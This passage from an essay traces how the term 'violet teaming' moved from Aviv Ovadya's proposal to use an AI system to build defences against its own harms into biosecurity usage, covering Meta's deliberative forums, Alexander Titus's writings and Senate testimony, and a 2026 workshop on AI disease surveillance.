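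The pilots showed that strangers with different politics could discuss a hard question online and reach agreement. In a survey afterwards, 80% of participants said that users like them should have a say in policy. The exercise was weaker as a way of finding the best policy, because BIT had not told participants how well each option was likely to work, and some of them struggled to tell misleading posts from false ones.

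### Whether companies will act on the results

In September 2022 Meta told Platformer that its policy teams were considering the results, but would not say what the assemblies had decided. BIT later published the outcome and listed what Meta said it was doing in response, including a tool for attaching climate information to comments and further support for its existing Climate Science Center. These measures are consistent with the vote, but several were part of work already under way, so it is hard to know what the assemblies changed.

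Meta has continued with what it now calls Community Forums. It held one on AI chatbots in 2023 with 1,545 people in four countries, and one on AI agents in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States. Participants now answer surveys before and after deliberating, and Meta uses the results to inform its decisions. In its overview of the programme, updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change that a forum directly influenced, an automatic muting tool for its virtual worlds. Twitter had also agreed to try an assembly, but nearly everyone Ovadya was working with there lost their jobs before it could happen.

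So a company can listen to an assembly and then do as it likes, or drop the project. It may even benefit from doing so. *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint, Up to a Point* discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's content decisions, and notes that such a body can shield a company from criticism by creating "the appearance of oversight". An assembly could do the same if the company chose its question and options.

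Ovadya's advance promise partly answers this, because it makes a refusal visible and embarrassing, but it doesn't make the result binding. BIT and Meta don't describe any such promise in the 2022 pilots, though BIT found that participants' support for further assemblies depended on Meta acting on their recommendations.

His later work deals more directly with power. *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an article from October 2023, argues for assemblies that use AI to help them deliberate and could operate across borders. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which he co-wrote, sets out a scale for how much of a decision an authority has handed over to a democratic process. At the lowest level, a company writes its own rules on, for example, how far its AI may try to persuade people. The scale separates the quality of a discussion from its power, and Meta's forums would score much better on quality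 than on power.

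## How biosecurity researchers adopted and changed the term

Ovadya's later work dealt mainly with democratic control of AI. Much of the later writing on violet teaming comes from biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms, including those made on purpose. Biosecurity researchers kept the name but gradually changed what a violet team does.

### Pairing risks with opportunities

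Alexander Titus began the change in July 2023, four months after Ovadya's thread, when he posted the preprint *Violet Teaming AI in the Life Sciences*. He called for a "violet teaming paradigm" that would pair research on the risks of AI in biology with research on its opportunities. Titus holds a doctorate in machine learning and genomics and had been the US Defense Department's principal director for biotechnology, according to the notice for his USC/ISI seminar of the same title.

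Ovadya had paired each harm with a defence against it, but Titus paired harms with benefits, which do not necessarily protect anyone. A model that helps chemists find a cancer drug is an opportunity in his sense, but the drug does nothing to stop someone else from using the model to design a toxin.

In his slides for the National Academies, Titus gave one example of the benefits of engineering viruses and one of the risks. Doctors treated a dying teenager with engineered phages, which are viruses that attack bacteria, and she recovered. Canadian researchers rebuilt an extinct horsepox virus from DNA they had ordered by mail. An AI system that makes such work easier is therefore dual-use, meaning that people can use it to help or to harm.

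The slides state the goal as "max(benefit) while min(risks)". In general, nobody can do both at once. A model that never helps with viruses carries the least risk but can't help develop new phage treatments, while a model that helps with every request offers the most benefit but also carries the most risk. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk a given benefit is worth. Titus recognised part of this problem when he said that analysts had no methods yet for quantifying the opportunity costs, the benefits society gives up when it chooses caution. He also wanted public discussion of these costs and more specialists trained in both AI and biology.

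At this stage he still described violet teaming much as Ovadya had. In an interview excerpted in The MLSecOps Podcast's *Season 2 Finale*, he credited the *Wired* essay and spoke of using the AI systems that worry people to limit their own misuse. His example was to train a model to ignore the features that make a virus contagious or deadly, while still learning what makes a phage better at attacking particular bacteria. This may be hard because phages infect and kill cells, so the model would have to learn about infection in bacteria without learning much about infection in people. Such training would also change the model itself and give nobody outside the company a new defence.

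### Safeguards built into models

A month later, Titus and Russell (2023), citing Ovadya's essay, defined violet teaming in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* as a combination of red teaming and blue teaming that prioritizes ethics and social benefit. Purple teaming also combines red and blue, but they thought it was too technical, and they wanted developers to consider social benefit while designing a system rather than afterwards.

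Titus and Russell's examples are mostly safeguards inside models. One is a programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to make models harder to deceive. Another is "self-destructing models", which developers train so that they are hard to adapt to harmful uses. Peter Henderson and colleagues had posted their work on these in November 2022, before Ovadya proposed violet teaming, so Titus and Russell were applying the new term to existing research.

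Their main biological example is a model that screens its own designs. Suppose a biologist asks it for proteins that attach to a certain type of cell. As the model generates candidates, it checks each for signs of danger, such as features linked to virulence, and discards the dangerous ones before the biologist sees them. Donkor, Walsh and Titus (2024), in *Computing in the Life Sciences*, give the same example a year later. They define violet teaming as pairing red and blue teams to reduce harm and increase benefit "using the very technology that poses potential security risks". This definition keeps Ovadya's idea of using the same system but leaves out the institution that the system might harm.

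Preventing a model from outputting a dangerous protein is much like making a chatbot refuse to write a fake bank notice. Ovadya thought such fixes were insufficient, but they make more sense in biology, where a single virus could kill many people and stopping a few outputs could prevent a great deal of harm. An attacker can still look for another model, or switch off the screening if it is a separate program and the model is free to download.

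A biological project could also satisfy Ovadya's definition. Suppose testers find that a protein-design model can disguise known toxins. The developer gives early access to companies that make DNA to order and check their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. The companies use the model to generate thousands of disguised toxins and improve their checks until those toxins are caught. The improved checks would also stop a customer who had designed a toxin with a different model.

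Titus and Russell also apply the term well beyond models. They describe the European Commission's proposed AI rules as bringing the aims of violet teaming into policy, and say that violet teaming could extend to designing AI that promotes participatory democracy. In response to two US Senate bills on AI and biological threats, they suggest that the US health department could convene "violet teams" of AI and biotechnology experts to model risks and stress-test systems. They also warn that undue regulation of AI in the life sciences would probably damage the economy and national security.

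### Advice on the costs of regulation

That concern became central when Titus addressed the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on 6 December 2023, at a session on "doomsday scenarios". He discussed AI that makes it easier to obtain biological weapons. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, told senators that most of the discussion had come from AI developers and biosecurity specialists. He recommended that policymakers also hear from economists, ethicists, healthcare providers, lawyers and social scientists, an approach he called violet teaming.

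Economists would estimate what society loses by restricting AI and what it loses in the long run by doing nothing. Clinicians and drug developers would explain how a rule might delay new treatments. Titus feared that legislators would overlook such losses. He described a neglected doomsday scenario in which frightened governments restrict AI in biotechnology, people die because nobody developed the drugs they needed, and others go hungry because food production stalls. He did not estimate how likely this was.

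He was just as demanding about evidence on the other side. He had asked teams testing whether chatbots could help with biological weapons how much of the same information was already on the internet. As far as he knew, nobody had made the comparison. Without that comparison, a tester who gets an alarming answer cannot tell how much danger the chatbot has added.

The statement cites Ovadya's essay, but the violet team it describes examines proposed rules as well as AI systems, and it produces advice. Titus wanted outsiders to give policymakers their opinions, rather than build something with the model as Ovadya had proposed.

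He did keep one part of the original idea, writing that a "key aspect" of violet teaming was to use "the very technology of concern" against the dangers it creates. He thought AI and automated laboratories might speed up the response to a new pathogen. But he offered this as a reason not to restrict AI too tightly. He didn't propose a particular tool or a plan for giving defenders early access.

### The 2026 pilot workshop

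The fullest account of violet teaming in the newer sense is *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a report on a pilot workshop. Researchers from Georgetown University and Texas A&M University organised the workshop with money from the US National Science Foundation, and they chose AI for disease surveillance as its subject. While an ordinary test looks for a particular germ, such as influenza, the systems they had in mind would continuously monitor samples from people and the environment for any organism that might cause disease, including unknown ones.

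Each group followed one imaginary AI capability through three sessions, and played a different role in each:

1. As advisers to the Defense Department, the members chose the capability that would most improve disease surveillance.
2. As well-funded attackers planning to use a biological agent, they decided whether the same capability was worth acquiring, and had to say exactly how it would help.
3. As government programme managers, they planned how to introduce the capability, deal with the misuse they had just identified, and get past practical obstacles.

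Each group had four or five members, and the organisers tried to include a surveillance researcher, a specialist in AI or computational biology, a policy expert and a security expert. In each session, a moderator from the organising team led about an hour of discussion, answered questions about the scenario and took notes. A short debriefing followed.

When the groups played attackers, they found the AI capability less useful than they had expected from public debate, in which many people feared that AI tools for biology would help attackers design more dangerous germs. In this scenario, using the AI made their plans slower and more complicated than simpler methods would have.

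The groups worried more about false alarms. An attacker who broke into the surveillance system or corrupted its data could create a "smokescreen" of false positives to distract officials from a real attack or make them stop trusting the system. Suppose a laboratory normally receives two alarms a week and needs a day to check each. Forty false alarms would keep it busy for more than a month and could delay it from detecting a real outbreak.

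One group considered an attacker who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Better cybersecurity would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out, so the group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. The call would take little effort, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had corrupted the laboratory's own data. It also needs no AI, so it wouldn't count as violet teaming under Ovadya's definition.

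Policy experts noticed that one promising proposal required legal powers that the agency in the scenario didn't have, and the group revised it. Participants also identified limits on data sharing, secrecy rules and unstable funding as obstacles that technical staff might have missed.

Batalis and colleagues think the order of the sessions helped. Participants knew from the start that they would get a chance to fix whatever they found, and this seemed to make them more candid about misuse. But the order also gave groups a reason to rescue the valuable capability they had spent an hour choosing, and the third session required them to introduce it. The exercise was therefore poorly suited to deciding that nobody should build it. The organisers accept this to some extent, since they recommend the method mainly for technologies that are in clear demand or will probably arrive anyway. They add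 that it works best when a technology is far enough along to discuss realistically but still open to change.

Conversations wandered when participants lacked a shared grounding in one another's fields, so the organisers suggest an introductory session next time. They had also left details of the attack scenario open, and some groups lost time arguing over what to focus on. But the same open discussions produced the most original ideas.

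The exercise is weak evidence that violet teaming works better than other methods. There was no comparison group, so an ordinary red team might have thought of the smokescreen too, and any planning meeting with a government lawyer might have noticed the missing legal powers. The capability was imaginary, and nobody tested an attack on a real system or built a defence. The organisers designed and moderated the exercise, took the notes and judged the results, and they don't report how many groups took part. They say that their report is not a systematic evaluation and that the method needs more testing.

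The reassuring result about attackers deserves particular caution because it covers only capabilities that the participants had chosen for detecting disease, and a small group could have missed a serious misuse in an hour. The ideas about the telephone call and the missing legal powers are more convincing because readers can judge them without trusting the method that produced them.

Batalis and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had put violet teaming into practice before. Whether that is right depends on the definition, because Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which arguably meets Ovadya's conditions, had begun about seven months before their report appeared. Batalis and colleagues credit the idea to Titus and Russell, thank Titus for advice on the workshop's design, and do not cite Ovadya. Someone who learned the term from their report would not know that it originally involved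 building a defence with the system under suspicion.

### What the broader meaning gains and loses

The versions differ in what the team examines and what it leaves behind:

| Version | What is examined | Who takes part | What is produced | Must the same AI be used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadya (March 2023) | Harm from an AI system to an institution or public good | Testers, the developer and people building defences | A defensive tool | Yes |
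| Titus and Russell (August 2023) | An AI system and its effects on society | Red and blue teams, with experts on ethics and society | A safer system, or advice on policy | No, though they favour it |
| Titus (December 2023) | The risks of AI in biology and the costs of regulating it | Economists, ethicists, clinicians, lawyers and others | Advice to policymakers | No, though he calls it a key aspect |
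| Donkor and colleagues (2024) | An AI model used in biology | Red and blue teams | A system with built-in defences | Yes |
| Batalis and colleagues (2026) | A planned technology, from development to use | Experts in the field, AI, policy and security | Recommendations | No |

There is a good case for the broader meaning. Titus and Russell argue that people feel the effects of a technology in their social lives, so a team that wants to reduce the harm and keep the benefits has to consider how people will act "with, through, and because of" it. In a small example from the workshop, even an excellent surveillance tool would be useless to an agency with no legal power to run it. A broader team can also start earlier. Ovadya's testers need a working model, while the workshop's participants discussed one that nobody had built, at a stage when the plan is easy to change. A team that can choose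 any remedy can also pick a simple one, such as a telephone.

The drawback is that people can no longer tell from the name what has been done. Batalis and colleagues suggest that developers could "violet team" their own prototypes. If the developer of the scam-writing chatbot announces that it has done so, it may have trained the chatbot to refuse more requests, asked economists what a ban on chatbots would cost, or held an afternoon's discussion among experts. A bank's customers would have a new service to check their messages only if the developer had violet teamed in Ovadya's sense.

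The other activities are worth doing, but they already have names. Training a model to refuse is blue teaming, and estimating the costs of a rule is cost-benefit analysis. The workshop was a scenario exercise, a term its organisers also use. Ovadya's proposal had no established name, which is a good reason to reserve "violet teaming" for it.
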